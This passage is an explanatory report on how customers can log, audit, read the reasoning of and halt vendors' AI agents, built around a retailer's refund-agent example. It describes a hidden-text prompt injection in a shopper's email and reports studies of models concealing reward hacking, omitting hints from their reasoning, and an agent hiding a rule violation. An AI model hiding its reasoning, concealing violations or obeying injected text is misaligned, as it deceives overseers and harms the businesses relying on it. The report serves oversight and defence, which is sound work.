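CoSAI's list has only six headings and probably omits times and results because they seemed obvious. The omission of the model version matters more, because a customer can't easily find that elsewhere. CoSAI also asks for messages between agents, the model's reasoning where available, and attempts to exceed the agent's limits. If the vendor's software blocks an attempt to pay $600, the request never reaches the payment processor, so only the vendor could have a record of it.

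The log needs a separate field for authority because an agent often acts under someone else's. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post by Auth0, which sells login software, describes agents that use digital passes issued to an employee. The connected system then logs the agent's action as the employee's, even if the employee was asleep at the time. When agents use a shared account instead, the log leaves out the employee's name. Recording the requester and the account separately avoids both problems.

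Many vendors format their logs according to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It represents a run as a trace, which is a set of timed steps called spans that can be nested. Its conventions for AI systems set standard names for elements such as the agent, the model and the tool, so the same monitoring software can read logs from several vendors. But the conventions make it optional to record the parameters and results of tool calls, partly because these can contain sensitive data. Recording approvals may also require a custom field.

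A standard format therefore doesn't guarantee useful contents. Anthropic can stream OpenTelemetry records from Cowork, its agent for office work, to a customer's own monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, these records contain shortened summaries of what Cowork sent to each tool. For what the tool returned, they contain only details such as its size and whether the call succeeded. From a record like that, the retailer could learn that a policy lookup had worked, but not what the policy said.

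### Reconstructing a bad refund

In the earlier case, the retailer cut its refund period from 30 days to 10, but the agent still refunded a 12-day-old kettle. Suppose the policy changed on March 9 and the agent issued the refund on March 14. A log of the run might begin with the run's ID (8841), the agent's version (12), the model's version (February 3) and the trigger (email 3307 from the shopper). The entries would follow.

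| Time | Tool call and parameters | Authority | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:09 | Read order 5512 | Agent's database account, read-only | Kettle, $60, bought March 2 | Not required |
| 10:02:14 | Search refund policy for "damaged goods" | Vendor's document store | Policy version 14: refunds within 30 days | Not required |
| 10:02:21 | Pay $60 for order 5512 | Agent's payment account, $100 limit | Paid, reference 90417 | Automatic, under the limit |
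| 10:02:24 | Email confirmation to shopper | Agent's mail account | Sent | Not required |

The order record was correct, and the agent opened a version of the policy that allowed the refund. But it read version 14 five days after the retailer wrote version 15. The retailer now only has to ask the vendor whether and when version 15 arrived.

The retailer can also use the log to work out how much the mistake cost. It can search for every run since March 9 that read version 14. If it finds 40 refunds averaging $60 that the new policy would have ruled out, the total is $2,400.

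If the log were less detailed and its second entry contained only "consulted refund policy: success", the retailer couldn't tell whether the agent had read an old policy or misread the new one. These problems need different remedies, because replacing a document won't help if the model misreads it.

### What vendors supply now

Most current logs are product features, and the details vary by vendor and often by plan.

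OpenAI writes its workspace agents' logs to files that each cover about ten minutes. It aims to log 99% of events within 30 minutes, so if a retailer's agents generate 30,000 events a day, about 300 could arrive later. The logs record the agent's messages, its calls to connected apps, each use of its memory, and when each run starts, finishes or fails. Through a related service, customers can also retrieve traces of every run and every agent's full configuration and change history. OpenAI's overview doesn't specify how much of each tool call's parameters and results a trace contains, so a customer should check this with a test run.

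These delays are short enough for investigating a complaint but far too long for stopping a refund, which takes less than a minute.

OpenAI includes the logs in its Enterprise and Edu plans but not in its cheaper Business plan, which also offers workspace agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes an analytics page that shows how many people have used an agent and how many times it has run. A small shop on the Business plan could give an agent access to its payment system and see little more than the agent's conversations and these counts.

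Anthropic provides fuller records of some agents' work. Customers on its Claude Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions, which include the user's prompts, Claude's responses, and the tool calls and their results. Anthropic cuts each tool result at 10,000 bytes by default, or around 1,600 English words. The transcript would omit the end of a long refund policy unless the customer requested the larger limit of about a megabyte.

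In sessions on an employee's own computer, the transcript records which model produced each response but leaves out the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions. Anthropic also warns that a transcript of these sessions shows what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If Claude starts a program that deletes a folder, for example, the transcript contains the command and whatever the program reported back. Anthropic's documented format for cloud sessions doesn't include the model, although a customer is least able to check which model is used when the agent runs in the vendor's cloud.

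Coverage depends on how the customer reaches the model. The transcripts exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when a business uses it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The same service gives customers that build agents on Anthropic's platform a feed of account activity, but Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists conversation content only for Claude Enterprise. A retailer that builds its refund agent on Managed Agents has to fetch the run history from Managed Agents instead.

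Vendors sometimes sell an agent before their logs cover it. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, compliance teams could already use the service to review ordinary chats with Claude, but could not use it to review sessions with these two agents until it added their transcripts.

Microsoft's audit records come closer to covering the fields listed above. They include the user, the time, the agent's ID and version, the model's name, version and publisher, and the files or emails that the agent read, created or changed. These records are part of Microsoft's standard auditing service. Records of other companies' AI products are off by default, and Microsoft charges for them by volume. For Agent 365, Microsoft tells customers to audit an agent as they would a user, and the records cover the agent's interactions with people, tools and other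 agents.

Salesforce takes a more technical approach with its Agentforce customer-service agents. *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* explains how a customer can request a session's trace by its ID and receive it in OpenTelemetry format, which common monitoring products can read. This suits a company with its own engineers, but a florist would have to find the session ID, send a request from a program and interpret nested spans.

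### The gap between the agent and its tools

Even a complete vendor log covers only what happens inside the vendor's system. Most agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to data and software. It replaced the custom connections that each vendor used to build. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, software engineer Duraphe says the latest release lets a company decide centrally which agents may use which systems. But MCP has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, so a company may control an agent's access and still be unable to follow a particular action from one system to the next.

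When the refund agent looks up an order through MCP, the vendor's harness sends a request to a connecting program, which queries the retailer's database. The harness, the connecting program and the database may each keep a separate record. If the records don't share a run ID, the retailer has to match them by time and content. That's easy with ten refunds a day, but with 5,000, the agent starts a new run every 17 seconds on average, and several runs will often overlap.

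Companies can fill this gap themselves. Auth0 recommends attaching one stable ID to the whole workflow and passing it to every system involved. With a hosted agent, though, the vendor has to send the ID, because the customer doesn't run the harness, and the tool's owner has to store it. A retailer could reasonably ask for both before it signs. Sending the ID should take the vendor little work, since its software already needs some way to tell runs apart.

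### When the log leaves something out

In the summer of 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes summarized a file without the audit log naming it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, which draws on Korman's account, Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on August 17, 2025, but chose not to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix and found that the log now listed the files Copilot had used.

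The fault matters because customers use such logs to find out who has seen a confidential document. Some of the records lacked the detail an investigator would want, but they looked normal, so a business that checked its July records in September would have had no reason to doubt them unless it had read about the fault elsewhere.

Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) compared the events listed in Microsoft's documentation with those that appeared in the log. In late August 2025, four types of administrative change were missing, including changes to an agent's login and logging settings. Microsoft fixed all four by early October. When Datadog tested again in November, two were missing again, and in March 2026 they still appeared only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers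 said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

Datadog sells monitoring software, so it benefits when customers worry about gaps like these, but it published its tests and a dated account of its exchanges with Microsoft. Datadog's findings suggest that a customer shouldn't rely on the documentation or a single successful test. The retailer could run a test refund every month and check that each expected entry appears.

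### What a hash chain can prove

A vendor might also change a log later, for instance to hide a mistake that could cost it money. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and a good hash function will almost certainly give a different code if even one character changes. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

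Real digests are too long to work out by hand, so the example uses a toy version. It is calculated by adding the number in the entry to the previous digest, multiplying the sum by 7 and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Number | Previous digest | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 5512 | 5512 | 0 | 584 |
| Read policy version 14 | 14 | 584 | 186 |
| Pay $60 | 60 | 186 | 722 |

Suppose the vendor changes "14" to "15" to hide that its system served an outdated policy. The digest of that entry becomes 193, but the payment entry still contains 186, so anyone who checks the chain will notice. The vendor could recalculate the payment entry to make the chain consistent again, but the final digest would then be 771 instead of 722. If the retailer wrote down 722 on the day of the refund, it can prove that someone changed the log.

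But if the vendor's software never recorded the policy lookup, the payment entry would directly follow the first entry and have a digest of 508. That chain is consistent, and the retailer would have written down 508. A hash chain can therefore reveal that a record was edited later, but not that the software failed to record an event. The faulty Copilot records would have passed that kind of check.

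*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a free program by Brian Kuan that adds a hash-chained log to an agent. Anyone can check the chain without the vendor's permission. Zorz notes that a vendor could still delete a whole day's entries and rebuild the chain, unless an outside witness regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Kuan hopes to fund the project by selling a witness service. He argues that vendors will adopt such logs to win customers, but says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying the program out.

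The program also stores only a digest and a redacted summary of a tool call's parameters, never the raw parameters. This protects shoppers' data but could make a bad refund harder to reconstruct. If the summary left out the policy version, the retailer would know that nobody had altered the entry but not which version of the policy the agent had read.

Anthropic already offers some customers a similar log for a different purpose. Its *Access Transparency* describes a signed record, now in beta, that Anthropic can only add to and that customers can verify on their own computers. The record covers occasions when Anthropic's staff look at a customer's prompts and outputs, so it would not record a refund. Still, it suggests that vendors could make their logs of agents' actions verifiable if enough customers asked.

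### Checking the vendor's log against the customer's records

To find events that the vendor never recorded, the customer needs a second record that the vendor doesn't control. The retailer has several. Its payment processor lists every payment, its database can log every read, and its mail system keeps every sent message.

Suppose the processor shows 412 payments from the agent's account on March 14, and the vendor's log shows 411. The totals differ by only one, but when the retailer matches the payments one by one, it finds only 409 in both records. Three payments have no entry in the vendor's log, so either the log is incomplete or someone else used the agent's account. Two log entries have no matching payment, perhaps because the agent recorded refunds that later failed, in which case two shoppers may still be waiting for their money.

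The comparison is much easier if the agent has its own accounts and the vendor puts the run ID in each payment's reference field. But when a business's own software starts an OpenAI workspace agent, OpenAI confirms the request without returning a run ID, so the business has to find the run in its logs by time and content. The retailer also has to wait for late entries, and remove duplicates so that it doesn't mistake one refund for two. OpenAI delivers each event at least once, so some can arrive twice, and it gives each event an ID so that customers can discard the copies.

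Software has to do most of the checking. Kuan cites a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. Zorz calculates that reading them at one a minute would take 12 days without a break. Matching payments is simpler than investigating an attack, and an ordinary spreadsheet can handle a few hundred payments a day.

Reconciliation can only catch actions that reach a system outside the vendor's control. It would miss an unlogged policy lookup, because the lookup happens on the vendor's platform. The retailer could fix this by keeping the policy on its own server and having the agent fetch it for each refund, which would leave a record of every read and prevent the agent from using an old copy. A business that uses Microsoft for both its file storage and its AI assistant has a harder problem, since Microsoft produces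 both sets of records.

### How long to keep logs, and who should hold them

The customer has to turn on some logs before it needs them. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* explains that recording starts when a customer first enables the service and that Anthropic can't fill in earlier activity. A retailer that enables it after a bad refund will find nothing about that refund, much as the Commerce Department found nothing after the Storm-0558 attack. Anthropic's OpenTelemetry export from Cowork is also off until an administrator sets it up.

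Retention periods vary widely, even within one vendor's products. Anthropic keeps the activity feed for six years. It keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years by default, but generally for only 30 days if the customer has enabled the settings for US health-privacy law. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period, and Anthropic deletes the ones from its Slack agent when the customer removes the agent from the channel. An employee who removes the agent while tidying up Slack could therefore accidentally delete the record of everything it did in that channel.

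Microsoft keeps its pay-by-volume records of other companies' AI products for 180 days. Customers can pay to keep many of Microsoft's own audit records for up to ten years. But *Control 1.7*, a guide to auditing Microsoft's agents, warns of a fixed one-year limit on records created by applications rather than by people. That limit might apply to the records of an agent that acts under its own identity.

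CoSAI makes the customer responsible for deciding how long to keep agents' logs, and the platform company responsible for providing the controls. A sensible period depends on how late a complaint can arrive. Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada lasted about 15 months, so a vendor that deleted logs after 180 days would have erased the record well before the ruling. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 5,000 refunds a day would produce about 37 gigabytes a year if each run takes up 20 kilobytes, and that fits on a memory stick.

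The better argument for deleting logs is that they contain shoppers' personal data and lawyers can demand them. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files too. The retailer could reduce these risks by keeping full logs for a year or two, and after that only basic details such as the order number, the policy version and the amount.

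A single copy of the log is risky whoever holds it. The vendor could lose or alter it, and a retailer at fault would have a motive to delete it. If both hold copies and an outsider holds the digests, neither can change the record unnoticed. A large customer could pay a witness service to hold the digests. A florist could do nearly as well with a daily email from the vendor giving the number of entries and the latest digest, because the florist's mail provider would hold a dated copy that the vendor couldn't edit.

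## Should customers see the agent's reasoning?

A complete and unaltered log shows the retailer what its refund agent did, but often not why. The retailer might find the reason in the notes that many models write before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model may restate the request, try an approach, check it and abandon it before producing an answer or a tool call. The model developer decides who can read these notes. It can show them whole, show a summary, provide an encrypted copy that only the developer can open, or show nothing.

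### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show customers the raw reasoning of their leading models. The table draws on OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (as of June 2026), Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and Google Cloud's *Thinking*.

| Developer | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden | On request; some customers may have to verify their organization first | On request |
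| Anthropic | Hidden | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones | Always |
| Google | Hidden | On request for developers, by default in its Agent Studio; can be empty | Always |

The encrypted copy exists because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool returns a result. The harness sends the copy back with the result, and the developer's servers decrypt it. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for all of the reasoning, including the part customers can't read. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs on a personal computer and finding only a 600-character code. Asking the model directly may not help either, because several of Anthropic's newer models can refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

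Customers used to see more of the models' reasoning. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full, and customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models could ask for it "in rare cases". Google also showed the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro before removing it. Businesses can still read everything that an openly released model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss writes, as a user points out in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

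These policies affect vendors as well as their customers. HubSpot would ordinarily receive at most a summary from OpenAI for its Breeze agents. It sees any plan the model includes in its visible output, but it can't give the retailer raw reasoning it never received. A right to the raw text would therefore have to bind the model developer. For now, customers are entitled even to summaries only in the weakest sense, that developers offer them.

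### Two refunds with the same log

Suppose two shoppers each report a cracked $60 kettle. The retailer's policy requires the agent to ask for a photo unless the shopper has described the damage clearly. The agent pays both shoppers without asking for a photo.

| | First refund | Second refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Read the order, search the policy, pay $60, send a confirmation | The same |
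| Reasoning | The shopper describes a crack along the spout, so no photo is needed | The email states that this claim is pre-approved, so no photo is needed |
| What the retailer should do | Nothing | Look for other emails with the same sentence |

The second shopper had added the sentence about pre-approval in white text on a white background, which is a simple prompt injection. The retailer has the email and could find the sentence by searching for it. But it receives thousands of emails a day, and nothing in the log gives it a reason to look closely at this one.

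The retailer could also use the reasoning to find out whether the agent misread an instruction. Suppose the agent opens the new policy, which allows refunds within 10 days, and still refunds a kettle bought 12 days ago. The log shows that the agent had the right policy and purchase date but made the wrong payment. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the kettle arrived nine days ago, the retailer knows that the agent counted from delivery, and can fix this by adding "of purchase" to the policy.

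Developers already used reasoning in this way when they could. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that they relied on Gemini's raw reasoning to find where its logic had gone wrong, and that some called its removal a "massive regression". *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more worrying case, in which an agent from an official Google tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool and broke an explicit rule in its instructions. Its output concealed the violation, but its reasoning suggested that it knew it had broken the rule. The researchers accept that such extracts are "slippery evidence" on their own and use them to form hypotheses.

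### Why developers withhold it

The main commercial objection is that a rival could send a model a million hard questions, collect the reasoning and train its own model to imitate it. This would cost much less than working out the methods independently. Anthropic's documentation says only that summaries of the reasoning prevent "misuse", but this kind of copying is the misuse developers most often have in mind.

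A rival trying to build a model that writes software would learn little from a retailer's refund records. But a developer can't easily tell a retailer from a rival that has opened an account under another name. The objection to showing customers the reasoning is therefore strong for a general platform, where the customer can ask the model anything, and much weaker for a finished agent that only handles refunds.

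Reasoning may also contain material the developer or vendor has good reason to withhold. A model might work through a dangerous request before refusing it, and Anthropic encrypts some passages for safety reasons even when a customer has asked for summaries. A refund agent's reasoning might reveal trade secrets, such as the vendor's standing instructions. It would also repeat shoppers' names and complaints, but the retailer already has those.

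The last objection is that showing customers the reasoning could make it less informative. If customers complain whenever an agent writes something alarming, the developer will be tempted to train the model to write more reassuringly. The model might then behave as before but leave the alarming parts out of its reasoning.

### How far the text can be relied on

Even without that kind of pressure, a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so an honest account should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

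The hidden sentence in the shopper's email works much like a hint, although both models are now old and a refund isn't a multiple-choice question. If the 25% rate held, a retailer that read the reasoning behind 100 refunds steered by such a sentence would catch 25 and might wrongly clear the other 75.

Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, treats reading a model's reasoning as a promising way to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. But thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that the paper also shows that models under enough training pressure learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions, and keep hacking.

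Google has since reported a similar effect in one of its training runs, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase means 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

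In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't indicate how often a customer's Gemini agent hides a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

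A developer can accidentally train against a model's reasoning even if no customer reads it. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argues that such accidents may have given a misleading picture of Anthropic's current models, and that later models could partly inherit the problem. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on its models' reasoning to support the claims in its risk report. The objection about pressure is therefore mostly about training. A developer could show customers the reasoning and still refuse to train on their reactions to it, though customers would have to trust the developer to do so.

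Other evidence favors the reasoning text. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind paper that found reasoning is more faithful when the model can't do the task without it. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to solve a hard science problem while making their reasoning appear to be about a different subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't fool a second model on their own.

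That is reassuring for an agent that spends hours on a difficult investigation, because it has to do much of its work in the notes. It is less so for refunds, because a capable model can probably decide whether to refund a cracked kettle without writing anything down. According to *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The retailer is in that position with the two kettles, because the agent took the same actions in both cases.

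An agent's written reasoning may become less useful to customers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a newsletter post from the same week, notes that the technique can make written reasoning less faithful, but that nobody had reported this happening with Astra. A law that entitled customers to "the chain of thought" might therefore give them less useful information each year.

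### Summaries, sealed copies and outside readers

There are several options between hiding the reasoning and publishing all of it. The table applies them to the second kettle refund.

| Arrangement | What the retailer could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action log only | The agent paid $60 without asking for a photo | The two refunds look the same |
| Summary of each run | Perhaps that the agent treated the claim as pre-approved | The summary may leave this out |
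| Raw text after an incident | Whether the agent mentioned the pre-approval, and in what words | Someone has to suspect the run first |
| Access for an assessor only | An outsider's answer to a specific question about the run | Too expensive for a $60 refund |
| Raw text of every run | The same as after an incident, plus any other run that mentions pre-approval | Exposes the most to copying |

Summaries are the easiest option to provide because developers already produce them. GSA also settled for summaries in its final clause, though of the agent's recorded actions and not of its reasoning. With Anthropic's models, a different model writes the summary, so the clue about pre-approval could also be lost at that step, although Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas. Summaries can also be missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*,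 another thread on OpenAI's forum, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff confirmed that its o3 model sometimes left them out, particularly when the request included tools, as agents' requests often do, and said the company had improved them for GPT-5.

Summaries have one advantage over raw text. If customers dislike what they read, the developer can polish the summaries and leave the reasoning alone. Its safety staff can then still learn from the reasoning, though customers would be reading a polished account of it.

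Some of Anthropic's newer models can also write a short progress update before a tool call, and customers can switch these updates on while the reasoning stays hidden. The model writes them for the person watching, so a clerk would probably find them easier to follow than the reasoning. They are closer to an employee's report to a manager than to the employee's thoughts, and the model can skip them.

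Releasing raw text after an incident looks promising because the sealed copies already exist. The vendor could store them with the action log, and if a refund went wrong, the developer could open the copies from that run. A rival could hardly train a model on the dozen or so runs a year that a retailer might dispute. The developer would have to agree to this in advance and remain able to open old copies for as long as the retailer keeps its logs. It would also need a rule on what counts as an incident, or a rival could collect large amounts of raw text by reporting incidents constantly.

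An outside assessor could read the raw text without passing it on, which protects the developer's secrets best. No one would hire an assessor over one small refund, but a single assessment could help thousands of customers. For example, the assessor might compare the raw reasoning with the summaries for 500 refunds and find that 40 summaries left out the deciding reason. Every retailer using that agent would then know that about 8% of its summaries were likely to be misleading.

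The retailer can also test why the agent acted as it did without reading its reasoning, much as Chen and colleagues tested their models. It could run the second shopper's email through a test copy of the agent 20 times with the hidden sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent asks for a photo twice with the sentence and 18 times without it, the sentence almost certainly changed its decision, whatever reasoning it wrote at the time. The retailer needs a way to run this test without paying out real money, and the vendor must still be running the same version of the model.

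## Should customers be able to watch and stop an agent while it works?

Logs and written reasoning can help the retailer work out why its agent paid the shopper who hid a sentence in the email, but by then the shopper already has the money. To prevent the payment, the retailer needs to be able to see and refuse the agent's request before the payment processor acts on it.

Some tools let customers watch an agent or stop it, but not both. A live feed might show a clerk a payment a second after the agent makes it, when it is too late to refuse. A cap on refunds can block a payment even if nobody is watching.

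### Where a customer can step in

| Control | What the customer sees | What it can prevent | Does the vendor have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a write action (one that changes something in another system) | The proposed action | Any action that the reviewer recognizes as wrong | Yes, by pausing the run |
| Limits on parameters | At most, a record of refused requests | Any request that breaks a fixed rule, such as a refund above $100 | Not if the tool's owner enforces the limit |
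| Check by the customer's software before each tool call | The proposed call, often with its context | Any call that the software recognizes as wrong | Yes, by sending each call and waiting for an answer |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | The requests and replies that pass through it | Any request that passes through it | Only by letting the customer route the traffic |
| Live event stream | Each step as it happens | Nothing on its own | Yes |
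| Withdrawal of credentials | Nothing new | Later calls to that system | Not if the customer controls the account |
| Halt command | Whether the run has stopped | The rest of the run | Yes |

Most customers have these controls only if their vendor offers them. The US government is an exception, because GSA's clause gives it the right to suspend an agent. Article 14 of the AI Act will require a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems once those duties start, but it won't require one for a refund agent.

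By default, OpenAI's workspace agents need approval before every write action, but whoever builds an agent can change this to "Never ask" for some apps or set different rules for particular actions. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, the approval settings chosen by the customer's administrators apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while workspace agents follow the builder's settings. A retailer's security team could require approval for every change made in a chat, and a colleague in sales could still build an agent that makes changes in some apps without approval.

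The security team has other ways to prevent this. OpenAI lets administrators turn off many actions for the whole workspace and limit the parameters that apps will accept. Builders can set narrower limits for a single agent, such as allowing it to email only one company's addresses. These limits apply to what the agent requests, not to what an app returns. In OpenAI's example, a rule blocks email searches for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return a message that contains it. Such limits are therefore better for controlling payments than for protecting secrets.

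Mistral, the French AI company, has a similar default for its Work agent. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the agent stops before it creates, changes, sends or deletes anything in an external system. The user can approve that one action or choose "Always allow", which approves the same function in advance for the rest of the session.

Customers that build agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can connect their own software to check each tool call before the agent makes it. Microsoft sends this software the proposed call, the recent conversation, the results of earlier calls and the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool. The software then allows the call or stops the agent.

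In an example from Microsoft, a user asks an agent to email a customer called John Doe. The agent finds the right address but also blind-copies a hacker. The checking software spots the extra address and blocks the email. A log would have contained the same address, but only after the hacker had received the message.

A business without programmers can run this check with Microsoft's Defender security product or with one bought from another security company. A Microsoft notice republished by itelio gave the general release date as December 10, 2025, although Microsoft's documentation still carries a preview label. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar hook, which can call a web address of the customer's choice before Claude uses a tool.

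On Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a customer can get an equally strong check by running the tool in its own application. Anthropic's *Permission policies* distinguishes tools that run on Anthropic's servers from custom tools, which run in the customer's application. If the retailer sets up refunds as a custom tool, the agent can only request a refund, and the retailer's software controls whether the refund is issued.

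Anthropic lets customers allow every call to the tools on its own servers, require approval for each call, or have the server judge the risk. The server treats the customer's messages to the agent as evidence of what the customer wants. If a retailer's software forwards shoppers' emails to the agent as the retailer's own messages, a shopper's words could help get a payment approved. Anthropic advises customers to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let the writer of a forwarded message use without review.

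A gateway is a server that carries traffic between an agent and its tools, so the customer can set rules in one place. Customers of Managed Agents enter the address of each MCP server themselves and could enter a gateway's address instead. Steps that stay on the vendor's computers, such as a search of a policy that the retailer uploaded there, don't pass through the gateway. A payment request does, but without the reasoning behind it.

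Anthropic streams the events of each run to the customer and accepts an interrupt command. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the command immediately stops a response that the model is writing, but it can take longer to apply while tool calls are running. It also doesn't end open "workflow runs", which can keep working. Tightening the approval policy doesn't affect sessions already under way, because they keep the settings they started with. OpenAI's overview describes how administrators can unpublish or delete an agent, but it doesn't describe a command for stopping a run partway.

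Anthropic also offers a spending cap that automatically pauses an agent before its next request to the model, according to *Inspect sessions and track usage*. But the cap counts only what the customer owes Anthropic for running the agent, so an agent could pay out thousands of dollars in refunds without coming near it.

If the vendor's controls are slow or missing, the retailer can disable the agent's payment account. A business that has connected OpenAI's agents to Microsoft's apps can revoke OpenAI's permissions from its Microsoft account. Cutting off access this way works even if the vendor can't be reached, but some systems accept an existing login until it expires. It can also leave a run half finished. A shopper who gets a $60 refund but no confirmation may complain, and a clerk who can't find the refund may pay it again.

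### How quickly someone has to act

Suppose an agent makes one tool call every five seconds and its log arrives after 30 minutes. The agent will have made another 360 calls by the time anyone can read about the first, whereas a check before each call can stop the first one from running.

CoSAI says that every autonomous agent must allow immediate human intervention. The application developer has to build the means to intervene, and the customer has to train its staff to use them. CoSAI gives five tiers of intervention as an example. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that each response time is a maximum and that the agent keeps making a call every five seconds.

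| Tier | Trigger | Who acts | Response time | Further tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | Software | None set | No limit |
| T2: Active redirect | Agent is approaching a boundary | AI operations staff | 5 minutes | Up to 60 |
| T3: Pause and review | Breach of policy | Senior AI operations staff | 1 minute | Up to 12 |
| T4: Immediate halt | Safety violation | Incident commander | 10 seconds | Up to 2 |
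| T5: Emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Head of security or another executive | Immediate | None, or the one in progress |

These times are hard to meet with people alone. Few companies could reach an incident commander within ten seconds at 3 a.m., and an executive is likely to be even harder. To meet the times in the last two tiers, a company would probably have to authorize software to stop the agent and tell the executive afterward.

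The response time also starts only when someone or something notices the problem. In the log of the outdated refund policy, the agent paid for the kettle 12 seconds after its first tool call. A person watching a live stream would have had seven seconds after the policy search to notice the policy version and press the button.

A halt command is much more useful against a fault that repeats. If an agent that handles 5,000 refunds a day wrongly pays $60 each time, stopping it after one minute limits the loss to three or four payments, or roughly $200. After 30 minutes, the loss would be about $6,200.

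### Delay, cost and outages

Checking every call slows the agent down. Microsoft gives the customer's software one second to answer each check, so a kettle refund with four tool calls would take up to four seconds longer, which a shopper waiting for an email wouldn't notice. An agent that makes thousands of calls to analyze sales data could take an hour longer, but most of those calls only read records, and a customer could reasonably leave them unchecked if the vendor allows it.

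Software checks also seem to be fairly cheap. Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code uses a small amount of extra computing for each tool call, and Anthropic stopped charging for it on several plans in August 2026. Human review costs far more because it takes staff time. If a clerk needs 20 seconds to review a refund, reviewing 5,000 refunds a day would take about 28 hours. If the clerk reviews only refunds above the retailer's limit, and there are 200 of those a day, the work would take a little over an hour.

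Outages are a more serious objection, because if the agent has to wait for a check, a failure in the checking software can stop the agent from working. If the retailer's checking software fails for two hours, the agent can either pay the roughly 417 refunds due in that time unchecked or leave those shoppers waiting.

By default, Microsoft lets the agent continue if the check fails or takes too long, though administrators can choose to block it instead. With that default, a customer relying on the check may have no protection during an outage. With Anthropic's approval requests, a session waits indefinitely for an answer, so a refund that needs approval on Friday evening could wait until Monday.

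Neither default suits every action. It makes sense to block large refunds during an outage, because a late refund usually does little harm, but an agent that tells shoppers where their parcels are should probably keep running. Microsoft's setting applies to a whole environment, the space where a customer keeps a group of agents, so a retailer that wanted both defaults would presumably have to put the agents in separate environments.

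### Do people read what they approve?

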